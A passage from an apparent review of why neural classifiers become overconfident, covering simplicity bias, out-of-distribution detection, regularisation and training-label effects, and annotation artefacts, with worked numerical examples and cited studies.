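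An unfamiliar input can also produce a shorter representation while activating some units more strongly. Suppose a network has 100 units, and a familiar image gives each an activation of 1, so the representation has length 10. If an unfamiliar image gives 95 units an activation of 0.3 and the other five an activation of 3, the length falls to 7.3. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports distributions that could produce this pattern. In a 50-layer network, activations on familiar images resembled the positive half of a bell curve, while those on unfamiliar images resembled the positive half of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and a longer tail. In a vision transformer, both distributions resembled half a bell curve and differed only in width, so the few extreme activations may be specific to certain architectures.

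Sun and colleagues traced much of the effect to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using averages and variances recorded during training. When they recalculated these from a batch of unfamiliar images, the extreme activations disappeared, and AUROC on one dataset of plant and animal photographs rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. This remedy is impractical because it requires knowing which images are unfamiliar. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations on unfamiliar images, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause. Still, applying training statistics to unfamiliar inputs can raise their logits, whichever features the network has learned.

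### Detecting what is missing

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that classifiers recognise unfamiliar objects mainly by the absence of learned features. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so the largest logit is smaller. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 units had activations above 1 for images from those classes, compared with only about 6 for images from the other four.

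To find which features belonged to the objects, the researchers blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. They counted a unit as detecting something in the object if blurring lowered the unit's activation. They then broke down the drop in the largest logit for individual unfamiliar images. For the image with the smallest logit, the drop was about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from weaker activation of units that detected the object and normally supported the predicted class. Over all 857 unfamiliar images, these units accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

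The hypothesis also predicts that a partly hidden familiar object will be mistaken for an unfamiliar one, and blurring the familiar objects did reduce AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Dietterich and Guyer also expect detection to fail when a photograph contains a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features.

These failures connect the familiarity hypothesis to simplicity bias. A network can detect that a feature is missing only if it has learned that feature, so one that recognises birds by the forest behind them won't detect that an empty forest lacks a bird. It may also assign too little confidence to a bird in a kitchen. An average over many unfamiliar images could hide both errors.

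Another experiment suggests that networks detect unfamiliar classes better when they learn more features. Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 classes and tested how well the networks detected images from ten others. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the novelty score still used only the logits of the original ten. The extra classes may have forced the networks to learn features they would otherwise have ignored, as simplicity bias would predict. But the networks also trained on nine times as many images, so separating the two effects would require a comparison with equal numbers of images.

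### Newer and larger models

Shorter representations may not explain falling confidence in modern networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 ImageNet models, many pre-trained on larger datasets. They dispute the general claim that unfamiliar images have shorter representations, and attribute earlier evidence for it mostly to simple networks and very long training. In several strong models, representation length varied widely even among familiar images, both within and between classes.

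Architecture is one reason to expect differences. As *GEODE* (2026) explains, vision transformers apply layer normalisation just before the classifier, which makes all representations nearly the same length. Confidence can then fall only if the representation's direction changes, and even a large change may have little effect. In the formula from Pearce and colleagues, at a fixed length of 10, reducing cos θ from 1 to 0.5 lowers confidence only from 0.9999 to 0.98. Kang and colleagues found their usual pattern in small networks with layer normalisation, but it may not hold in a large transformer that normalises its final representation.

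Training methods also affect how well OOD inputs are detected. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of a 50-layer network, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. They tested each version with 21 detection methods on eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. ReAct was among the detection methods whose performance fell most.

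Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularisation, including MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These methods compressed the representations, narrowed the range of the largest logits and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The architecture and the original images stayed the same, so the training method must have caused the change. It isn't clear whether the training method also made the networks rely on simpler features.

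The benefit of pre-training varies too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares six families of pre-trained vision models without fine-tuning. DINOv2, which is trained on unlabeled images, separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better than the others when images were scored by their distance to the nearest training representations. Fine-tuning on the familiar data did not always help, particularly when those data covered a wide range of subjects. These results fit Pearce and colleagues' suggestion that more varied representations reduce overlap, but the tests measured detection from representations, not the confidence of a classifier built on them.

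### Does feature overlap come from simplicity bias?

Discarding complex features can make the representations of different inputs overlap. In the two-feature example, if the representation contains only the simple feature, it is identical for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The network must then be equally confident on both, and no score based on the representation can distinguish them. This could explain why detection got worse when researchers strengthened a planted correlation between birds and backgrounds.

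Simplicity bias concerns features that predict the training labels, but much of the information a network discards doesn't predict them. A network trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need to represent the difference between animals and house numbers. If it gives a house number and a cat similar representations, it has discarded information irrelevant to its task, which a network with no preference for simple features could also do.

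Overlap can also reflect real similarity between the new inputs and the training data. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to classify new categories with high confidence when they closely resemble the training categories. This tendency probably contributes to the large overlap losses for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, since each dataset was part of the other's OOD test.

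Pearce and colleagues may have overestimated the overlap, because they counted as overlap everything that their density estimate failed to detect. Müller and Hein's results illustrate this risk with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this score wrongly accepted 58% of unfamiliar images for one strong model and 31% for another. Rescaling all representations to the same length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across the 44 models. The representations therefore already contained information that distinguished the images, but the original score captured it poorly. Pearce and colleagues used a more flexible density estimate, which should reduce this error but may not remove it.

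Simplicity bias can also cause overconfidence without any overlap. Suppose the representation keeps both features, but the last layer gives them weights of 4 and 0. The conflicting input (1, −1) then has a representation that never occurred in training. A density estimate can detect this, but the network's confidence remains at 0.98. Under Pearce and colleagues' method, this failure would count as extrapolation. The mean overlap loss of 7.4 points is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of simplicity bias.

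A more direct test would compare pairs of inputs that share the simple feature but differ in a complex one, such as a bird in a forest and an empty forest. Researchers could divide the distance between each pair's representations by the typical distance between the representations of two training images of the same class. A ratio well below 1 would indicate that the pair's representations overlap. Researchers would then train a second network on the same number of images, with the same classes and regularisation, but with the simple feature assigned at random so that it no longer predicted the label.

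If simplicity bias causes the overlap, the ratio should be low in the original network and clearly higher in the second. If it is low in both, there may be too few examples to learn the complex feature, or that feature may not predict the training labels. Training a third network on data in which only the complex feature predicts the label would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers should also record each network's confidence after temperature scaling on familiar held-out data, because a last layer that ignores the complex feature would leave confidence high even when the two representations are far apart.

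## Experiments that change the network or its training

Changing only one part of a network or its training can show whether that part affects confidence. Researchers have mostly changed the network's size, its regularisation or its training labels. Some of these changes greatly lower confidence, but the experiments rarely show whether the network has begun to use more features. They therefore test the rival explanations better than they test simplicity bias.

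### Size, normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues noticed that an older network didn't have the problem. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a 5-layer network designed in 1998 was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network designed in 2016 was more accurate but much too confident. To find out what had changed, they varied four ingredients separately:

- *Depth:* adding layers to a network with 64 filters per layer raised its ECE substantially.
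- *Width:* adding filters to a 14-layer network did the same.
- *Batch normalisation:* adding it to a 6-layer network raised the ECE, although accuracy improved slightly. This happened at both low and high learning rates.
- *Weight decay:* a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network, and the ECE kept falling well after accuracy had passed its peak.

Choosing the weight penalty that gives the best accuracy therefore tends to produce an overconfident network. Guo and colleagues saw the same conflict during training. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on the test images got worse.

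They don't claim to have found the cause of the historical change, and their experiments leave the mechanism open. Their own explanation is weight growth, which can go further in larger networks because they fit the training labels more completely. But depth could also affect confidence by changing which features the network uses, since Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more heavily on the more available feature. The weight-decay result is easier to interpret. Shah and colleagues found that changing the weight penalty didn't alter reliance on the simple feature in their experiments. If the same is true of CIFAR-100, weight decay lowered confidence without changing which features the network used.

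To recalibrate networks, Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling and a version that multiplies each class's logit by its own number. The fitted numbers were nearly equal, and this version worked about as well as a single temperature. The logits of all the classes were apparently too large by about the same factor, which is what weight growth would produce.

This success doesn't exclude simplicity bias. Suppose a two-class network uses only a simple feature and gives every input a logit gap of 8, for a confidence of 0.9997. It is right on the 95% of inputs whose features agree and wrong on the 5% whose features conflict. A temperature of 2.7 lowers its confidence to 0.95 on every input and its ECE to zero, but the network is still 95% confident on the inputs with conflicting features, and it gets all of them wrong.

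### Newer networks

In later networks, higher accuracy no longer came with greater overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* recounts that Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that the best image models of the time, such as vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. Their calibration also worsened less when the test images changed. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that many recent models, including vision transformers and their variants, were underconfident, and that many recalibration methods made this worse by overcorrecting.

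*Beyond Overconfidence* compares three older designs (ResNet, the original vision transformer and the Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but had higher ECEs, because they were underconfident. The table lists two of these models with three from Guo and colleagues. The two studies binned predictions differently, so small differences between their ECEs mean little.

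| Network | Test images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |

ConvNeXt is underconfident by about as much as DenseNet is overconfident, so its fitted temperature must be below 1. Its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 81.8% for the vision transformer.

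On ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs collected later by ImageNet's original procedure, the ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points in the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, but the rise was smaller in the newer models, which had started out underconfident. Most of them therefore ended up roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely changed images.

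The gap between old and new models on another set, ImageNet-A, is harder to interpret because the researchers who assembled its 7,500 photographs kept images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The ResNet-50 in the comparison was therefore bound to have low accuracy on them, which exaggerates its overconfidence relative to the other models.

Recalibrating an underconfident model on familiar data can make it overconfident elsewhere. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86 on familiar images. A temperature of 0.67 raises its confidence to 0.86. On blurred images, its confidence and accuracy were both 0.62, but the new temperature raises its confidence to 0.68. *Beyond Overconfidence* found this effect in EVA, where temperature scaling increased the ECE by 1.8 points on heavily damaged images and by 3.4 points on the most heavily damaged ones. Temperature scaling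 is still a useful control for weight growth.

Underconfidence doesn't seem to be built into the newer architectures. When the researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images, the ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does in older models. They conclude that the models' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly from extensive pre-training on similar images. That is plausible, but the medical task also had far fewer training images and only seven classes, so the experiment changed several things at once. Conflicting results for vision transformers are another reason to look beyond architecture. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* found many of them underconfident, while *Beyond Overconfidence* groups its example with the overconfident older models.

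None of these tests used images with conflicting cues. A network can be underconfident on average and still be equally confident whether or not a feature it ignores contradicts the one it uses.

### Training labels that ask for less certainty

*Beyond Overconfidence* lists architecture, pre-training data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence but doesn't separate them. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, is a good candidate because its effect on confidence is easy to calculate. It reduces the correct class's target probability from 1 to 1 − β, then shares the remaining β equally among all the classes, including the correct one. With β = 0.1 and 200 classes, the target is 0.9005 for the correct class and 0.0005 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by 7.5. Once the network reaches that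 gap, larger weights no longer lower the loss, so label smoothing removes the incentive for unlimited weight growth. A network that learns these targets and is right 95% of the time will be underconfident by about 5 percentage points.

MixUp also softens the targets. A blend of 70% of one image and 30% of another gets a target of 0.7 for the first image's class and 0.3 for the second's. The blend contains the simple and complex features in the same proportions, so a network can fit the target with either and doesn't have to learn how to respond when they conflict. In the two-feature example, blending (1, 1) with (−1, −1) gives (0.4, 0.4). Weights of (2.12, 0) and (1.06, 1.06) both produce the required 0.7 for class A. On the conflict (1, −1), the first network has a confidence of 0.89 and the second has 0.5. MixUp has lowered the first network's confidence from the 0.98 of weights (4, 0),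 but the network can still fit the targets without using the second feature.

These softer targets make a network worse at detecting unfamiliar images. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compared two releases of the pre-trained models in torchvision, a widely used software library. The second release used the same architectures but more training techniques. For the 50-layer ResNet, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, but the AUROC for unfamiliar images fell by about 12. Krumpl and colleagues had found a similar decline across many training methods and linked it to MixUp and other strong regularisation. Xiong and colleagues isolated the causes by training 18-layer networks on 200 ImageNet classes and adding one technique at a time.

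Label smoothing and MixUp each caused a large drop in AUROC when the score was the largest logit. Two techniques that alter only the images, erasing random patches and applying random changes such as brightness adjustments, had little effect. Longer training, a different weight penalty and averaging the weights over time also had little effect. But AUROC measures only ranking, so it would not reflect much of the overconfidence caused by longer training.

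Xiong and colleagues prove that label smoothing and MixUp reduce how much each training step raises the largest logit. In their networks, the logits of familiar images shrank by a larger proportion than those of unfamiliar images. Equal proportions wouldn't have affected detection, but unequal ones can change which image has the larger logit. For example, if a familiar image's largest logit falls by 30%, from 15 to 10.5, and an unfamiliar image's falls by 20%, from 14 to 11.2, the unfamiliar image now looks more familiar than the familiar one.

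The damage was mostly in the last layer. When Xiong and colleagues scored images by their distance to the nearest training representations instead, none of the techniques changed the AUROC by more than about 1 point. They also retrained only the last layer of pre-trained networks, without label smoothing or MixUp. Detection improved in both convolutional networks and transformers, and accuracy remained high. The representations had therefore kept information that the original last layer didn't use well, so feature overlap can't explain the whole decline.

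Changing the training labels can reduce overconfidence on familiar images but make unfamiliar ones harder to detect, without the network learning any new features. An experiment that reports only one of these outcomes could make the same training method appear either to reduce overconfidence or to cause it.

### Smaller and more linear networks

In *Simplification Is All You Need against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute neural networks' high confidence on OOD inputs to the networks' excessive complexity. At first sight, this contradicts the claim that networks are overconfident because they prefer simple features.

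Their method simplifies a network by training a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", which is called distillation, and by removing some of the student's ReLU operations. They remove a ReLU gradually by letting it pass a growing fraction of each negative value, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The unit then outputs every value unchanged and no longer adds any nonlinearity.

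In one set of experiments, Tang and colleagues used a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 to teach an 18-layer ResNet, and a 101-layer ResNet trained on the same data to teach a 28-layer wide ResNet. The OOD images were resized scene photographs from the LSUN collection and resized pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They compared their method with CEDA and ACET, which train a network to be uncertain about noise images, and with CCU, which adds an estimate of how familiar the input is. Distillation lowered confidence on OOD images, and removing ReLUs lowered it further. Tang and colleagues report that the combination outperformed the earlier methods.

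This only appears to contradict simplicity bias, because a network's simplicity is different from the simplicity of the features it relies on. The networks with weights (4, 0) and (2, 2) are both linear and the same size, but only the first ignores a feature. A huge network can also rely on a single colour.

Removing ReLUs would make some complex features unusable, such as a three-slab feature, which a purely linear network can't separate. On data that combine a linear feature with slabs, such a network has to use the linear feature, so its confidence shouldn't fall when the slabs disagree with it. Removing ReLUs might help when features differ in availability, as a large and a small coloured shape do, because Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks had little bias towards the more available feature. Testing either prediction would require images with known conflicts between features,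 which the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pictures weren't built to contain.

Simplification can also lower confidence by shrinking the weights without changing the features. The network would then be less confident on familiar images too, so lower average confidence on OOD images is weak evidence unless confidence on familiar images stays higher.

Distillation makes such shrinkage likely because it changes the training targets as well as the network's size. If a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 in a two-class problem, the student's loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2. The student's lower confidence could come from these softer targets, as with label smoothing. A smaller network also fits its training data less closely, which is the mechanism Guo and colleagues proposed for the effect of width and depth. To attribute the improvement to simplicity, researchers would need to compare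 students of different sizes that reach the same confidence on familiar images.

Hein and colleagues' theorem can't explain why removing ReLUs helps, since it applies to fully linear networks too. In another paper from this group, *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) construct artificial inputs near ambiguous boundaries between groups of training images and train the network to be less confident on them, instead of simplifying it. A network can thus become less confident on OOD inputs while keeping its full complexity, which weakens the case for excess complexity as a general explanation.

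### Networks made to use other features

To test the causal claim directly, researchers would have to make a network use features it had ignored, keep everything else the same, and measure its confidence on inputs where those features conflict with the ones it already used. Several methods attempt the first step. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a diverse set of models and found some that generalised better to out-of-distribution data. DivDis and the method in *Agree to Disagree* also train several classifiers, which fit the same labels but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

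Better generalisation usually means higher accuracy, which can improve while confidence stays the same. Suppose the complex feature determines the class, and training moves a network's weights on the simple and complex features from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Its accuracy on inputs where the features conflict rises from 0% to 100%, but its confidence stays at 0.98. The network still ignores one feature, now the simple one, and would be just as confident if that feature were the reliable one.

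Averaging the two networks lowers confidence when the features conflict. One network gives class A a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0.02, so the average is 0.5. When the features agree, the average is still 0.98. Shah and colleagues' ordinary ensembles had no members that disagreed in this way, because all of them relied on the same feature. But each member of the diverse pair is still overconfident by itself. If engineers train a diverse set and then keep only the member that performs best on some new data, they lose the calibration benefit.

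A fall in the average confidence would not be enough to show that simplicity bias caused the original overconfidence. If the training objective rewards disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, the ensemble members will disagree there whatever the cause. One control would be to train with the same objective on data with only one predictive feature. The members would then have no second feature to learn, so any fall in confidence must come from the pressure to disagree.

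In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) instead change the representation, dividing it into separate slots for different objects. Their method learns which objects usually appear together, then scores an image differently depending on whether it contains a single object, a typical combination or an atypical one. One of their examples shows a dog, which is a familiar class, and a shark, which is not. They argue that ordinary networks may attend only to the easiest familiar object. Dietterich and Guyer expected this failure when a familiar object appears beside an unfamiliar one.

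Dai and colleagues state that predicting from separate objects reduces overconfidence, but their main results concern detection. They also changed the representation and the score together, so a better ranking doesn't show that the classifier's own confidence fell. It also isn't clear that confidence should fall in this example, because "dog" is correct for part of the picture and a classifier without a shark class has no better label.

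Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, encourage diversity after training, during test-time adaptation. In this process a network adjusts itself to unlabelled test images, usually by changing the parameters of its normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. Shamsi and colleagues ran one such method five times on heavily blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The resulting networks were almost equally confident, with final entropy between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%.

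Their method keeps three copies of the normalisation parameters, adapts them together and averages the predictions. To counter simplicity bias, one version penalises copies that respond in the same way to small changes in the input. (The published formula has a minus sign that would reward similar responses, which is probably a misprint.) They tested a vision transformer that adapted to one image at a time, and averaged its accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage:

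| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9% |
| One adapted copy | 60.6% |
| Three copies, averaged | 62.2% |
| Three copies with the penalty on similar responses | 63.1% |

The penalty added only about 1 percentage point to the benefit of averaging. Most of these tests used noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, which make every feature harder to see but don't make features conflict with each other. The improvement may therefore have little to do with using neglected features.

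The main comparisons report accuracy but not calibration, though the five repeated runs with a single copy allow a rough estimate of overconfidence. A prediction with entropy H has a confidence of at least e^(−H), and the same bound relates average confidence to average entropy. If the reported figure of 0.245 is the average entropy over the test images, the average confidence was at least 0.78. Average accuracy was 38%, so the networks were overconfident by about 40 percentage points or more. The adaptation objective is enough to explain much of this gap, because it directly rewards confidence, whichever features the network uses. Shamsi and colleagues' three copies minimise the same entropy, so even full calibration results for their method would combine the effect of more diverse features with the opposing effect of an objective that raises confidence.

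## Evidence on labels and training data

Label smoothing and MixUp lower a network's confidence by softening its training targets. The way people collect data can have the opposite effect. Four kinds of training-data artefact can make a network overconfident, or disguise its overconfidence, whichever features it prefers:

- *Single labels on disputed inputs:* the dataset records one answer where informed people would give several.
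- *Selection by consensus:* the people building the dataset discard examples on which annotators disagree.
- *Label errors and duplicates:* some examples have the wrong label, and some appear more than once.
- *Annotation cues:* the annotators' working habits leave clues to the label that have little to do with the task.

### One label where people disagree

Majority votes distort training as well as the measurement of calibration. Suppose 70% of annotators would label a certain kind of blurry image "cat" and 30% "dog". If 51 annotators vote on each image, almost every label is "cat", and training rewards a confidence close to 1. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each image instead, training rewards a confidence of 0.7. The distortion therefore comes from the vote, not from recording only one label per image.

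In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, to make a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network on these images, using either the original labels or the full distribution of people's answers. The networks trained on the distributions were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

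The difference was largest on unfamiliar images, such as photographs of gazelles that counted as "deer". Accuracy on these rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%, but average cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.3, so the networks trained on single labels did worse on this measure than equal probabilities would have.

Any softening of the targets might have this effect, so Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds. They trained networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10H with different targets. The table gives the average cross-entropy on held-out images for one architecture, VGG.

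| Fine-tuning targets | Scored against people's answers | Scored against original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| MixUp | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Average human answers for each class | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human answers for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| A label drawn afresh from those answers each time | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The five methods score almost equally against the original labels, but the image-specific targets are clearly best when scored against people's answers, so the benefit doesn't come from softening alone. Drawing one label at a time works about as well as using the whole distribution, as the arithmetic for random annotators predicts.

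These experiments changed the training labels, so they are evidence about cause. The new labels may also have changed which features the networks used, but Peterson and colleagues didn't test this. Tao and colleagues instead kept each network fixed and changed only the labels used to fit the temperature. They tested a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10H and the language model RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 judgments each. The table gives the ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' answers.

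| Labels used to fit the temperature | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (no recalibration) | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority vote | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| All annotators' answers | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| One random annotator per example | 1.5% | 2.8% |

On ChaosNLI, recalibrating on even the majority labels removed 17 of the 28 percentage points of overconfidence. Most of the overconfidence there could therefore be detected without the dissenting annotators' labels, and it could have come from weight growth or another cause. On CIFAR-10H, majority labels hid most of the overconfidence. A more flexible recalibration method, which adjusts every logit using all the others, did slightly worse than a single temperature when fitted on majority labels. After temperature scaling on those labels, the gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who chose its answer grew steadily as annotators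 disagreed more.

This experiment confirms on real annotations what the toy problem suggested about recalibrating on majority votes. It doesn't prove that majority voting during training made the networks overconfident, because a temperature corrects excess confidence whatever its cause. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 calibration examples were enough to recalibrate on individual answers instead.

### Keeping only the clear examples

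Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, models a stricter procedure, in which an image enters the dataset only if all S annotators independently choose the same label. If a single annotator would choose label y with probability p_y, a kept image has that label with probability

P(y | kept) = p_y^S / Σ_k p_k^S

Three annotators all label the 70/30 image "cat" with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and "dog" with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The dataset therefore keeps 37% of such images, and 0.343/0.370 = 92.7% of those kept are labeled "cat". A network that learns these frequencies perfectly will be 92.7% confident on images that a single annotator would call a cat only 70% of the time.

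Raising every probability to the power S and rescaling them to add up to 1 is the same as multiplying all the logits by S. In this example, the gap between the two logits grows from 0.85 to 2.54. Consensus selection can therefore have the same effect on confidence as weight growth, even though the network has fitted its training data correctly. A temperature of 3 would reverse this effect, but engineers would find that temperature only with held-out images that had not gone through the same selection.

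Whether 92.7% is too confident depends on where the network will be used. Aitchison notes that the consensus probability is right for test images selected the same way, while the single-annotator probability is right for images "from the wild". A network can therefore be well calibrated on a benchmark built by consensus but overconfident when used on images that weren't selected this way.

Large image datasets went through some selection of this kind. According to Aitchison, the builders of ImageNet required a consensus of several annotators, and CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful images. But assuming unanimity exaggerates the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) calls it the most extreme form of curation imaginable and notes that real datasets often tolerate some disagreement. With five annotators, unanimity would raise the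 70% to 98.6%, while allowing one dissenter would raise it to 94.5%. Annotators who share habits or instructions also choose less independently than the formula assumes.

Aitchison developed the model to explain a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. These networks often perform better when researchers concentrate the average on the best-fitting weights, as if each training example counted several times. That extra weight is appropriate if each label stands for several agreeing annotators.

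To test this, Aitchison used galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 random images, and the other contained the 12,500 images on which volunteers agreed most, chosen so that both datasets had the same proportion of each class. Sharpening the average changed the test error by a factor of about 3 on the high-agreement images but by only about 20% on the random ones. In a second test on CIFAR-10H, sharpening helped a lot when each training image had one label and much less when it had about 50.

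These results support the idea that selection makes sharper predictions appropriate for the selected data. They don't measure overconfidence on the images that selection removes, because the galaxy networks were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on.

### Putting ambiguous examples back

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST by adding digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary handwritten digits. Networks trained on it spread probability across labels for the ambiguous digits and concentrated it on one label for the clear digits. Ordinary training can therefore produce appropriate doubt when the data include ambiguous cases. A matched network trained only on clear digits would show how much of the doubt came from the added examples.

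The networks' uncertainty didn't extend reliably to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. On pictures of clothing, the entropy of their predictions ranged from low to high, and networks trained on the same data could differ on the same picture. Restoring ambiguous examples is therefore a control for overconfidence on ambiguous inputs, but not on OOD inputs.

The difference also matters when researchers use uncertainty to decide which images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool containing 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When they chose the images with the highest softmax entropy, many of which were ambiguous, accuracy peaked at about 50%. It reached 70% with only 240 labelled images when they instead chose those whose internal representations were least like the training data.

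### Label errors and duplicates

Errors in test labels can make a sound model look overconfident. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them.

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.99 on every image and is right 99% of the time. If 3.3% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is only about 95.7%, so it appears overconfident by 3.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling on held-out data with the same errors would lower its confidence to 0.957 and make it underconfident about the true classes. The study found that removing or correcting the errors didn't change how models ranked. The errors could still affect measured calibration, because they could make every model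 look overconfident by a similar amount.

This effect is too small to explain the 16.5% ECE that Guo and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, unless that test set has far more errors than average. It matters more for networks that appear overconfident by only a few percentage points.

Random errors in the training labels tend to lower confidence. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a network that learns the label frequencies should be no more than 95% confident. It becomes overconfident if it memorises the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues' proof about training to convergence illustrates this. Consistent errors are harder to detect. If annotators always mistake one species of bird for another, the network learns the mistake with high confidence, and the mistake is scored as correct when the same annotators label the test data.

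Test images that duplicate training images can hide overconfidence. Suppose 10% of the test images are copies, and a network gets all of these right but only 85% of the rest, for a measured accuracy of 86.5%. If its confidence is 0.865 on every image, it looks perfectly calibrated but is overconfident by 1.5 points on new ones. Copies within the training set also give extra weight to their label. Three copies of a disputed image, all labelled "cat", contribute as much to the loss as matching labels from three annotators.

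### Clues that annotators leave behind

Annotation cues affect the features in the data as well as the labels. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

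Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had used shortcuts. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", and to write an implied sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a cause or a purpose.

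Gururangan and colleagues reported their classifier's accuracy, 67%, but not its confidence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports the confidence of another hypothesis-only model, which averaged 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment. Negation words were the strongest cues for contradiction. If the labels are equally common, the model's overall average confidence is 0.68, close to the accuracy of the earlier classifier. The match is only suggestive because the two models differ, but a classifier that never reads the premise may be well calibrated on SNLI.

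A model that learned to treat the word "no" as a sign of contradiction would be overconfident wherever that cue misleads. For example, "The beach is empty" implies "There are no people on the beach", but the word "no" would push the model towards predicting a contradiction. Few crowd workers would have written such a pair, so the ordinary test set would hardly reveal the problem.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove such cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also reached high accuracy on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests the models leave similar cues.

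### Separating the artefact from the bias

An annotation cue can affect a network without simplicity bias. If training examples containing "nobody" are nearly always labeled as contradictions, a learner with no preference for simple features should use the word too. Simplicity bias is the further claim that the network prefers the cue to an equally predictive but more complex alternative, as networks preferred the more available feature in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

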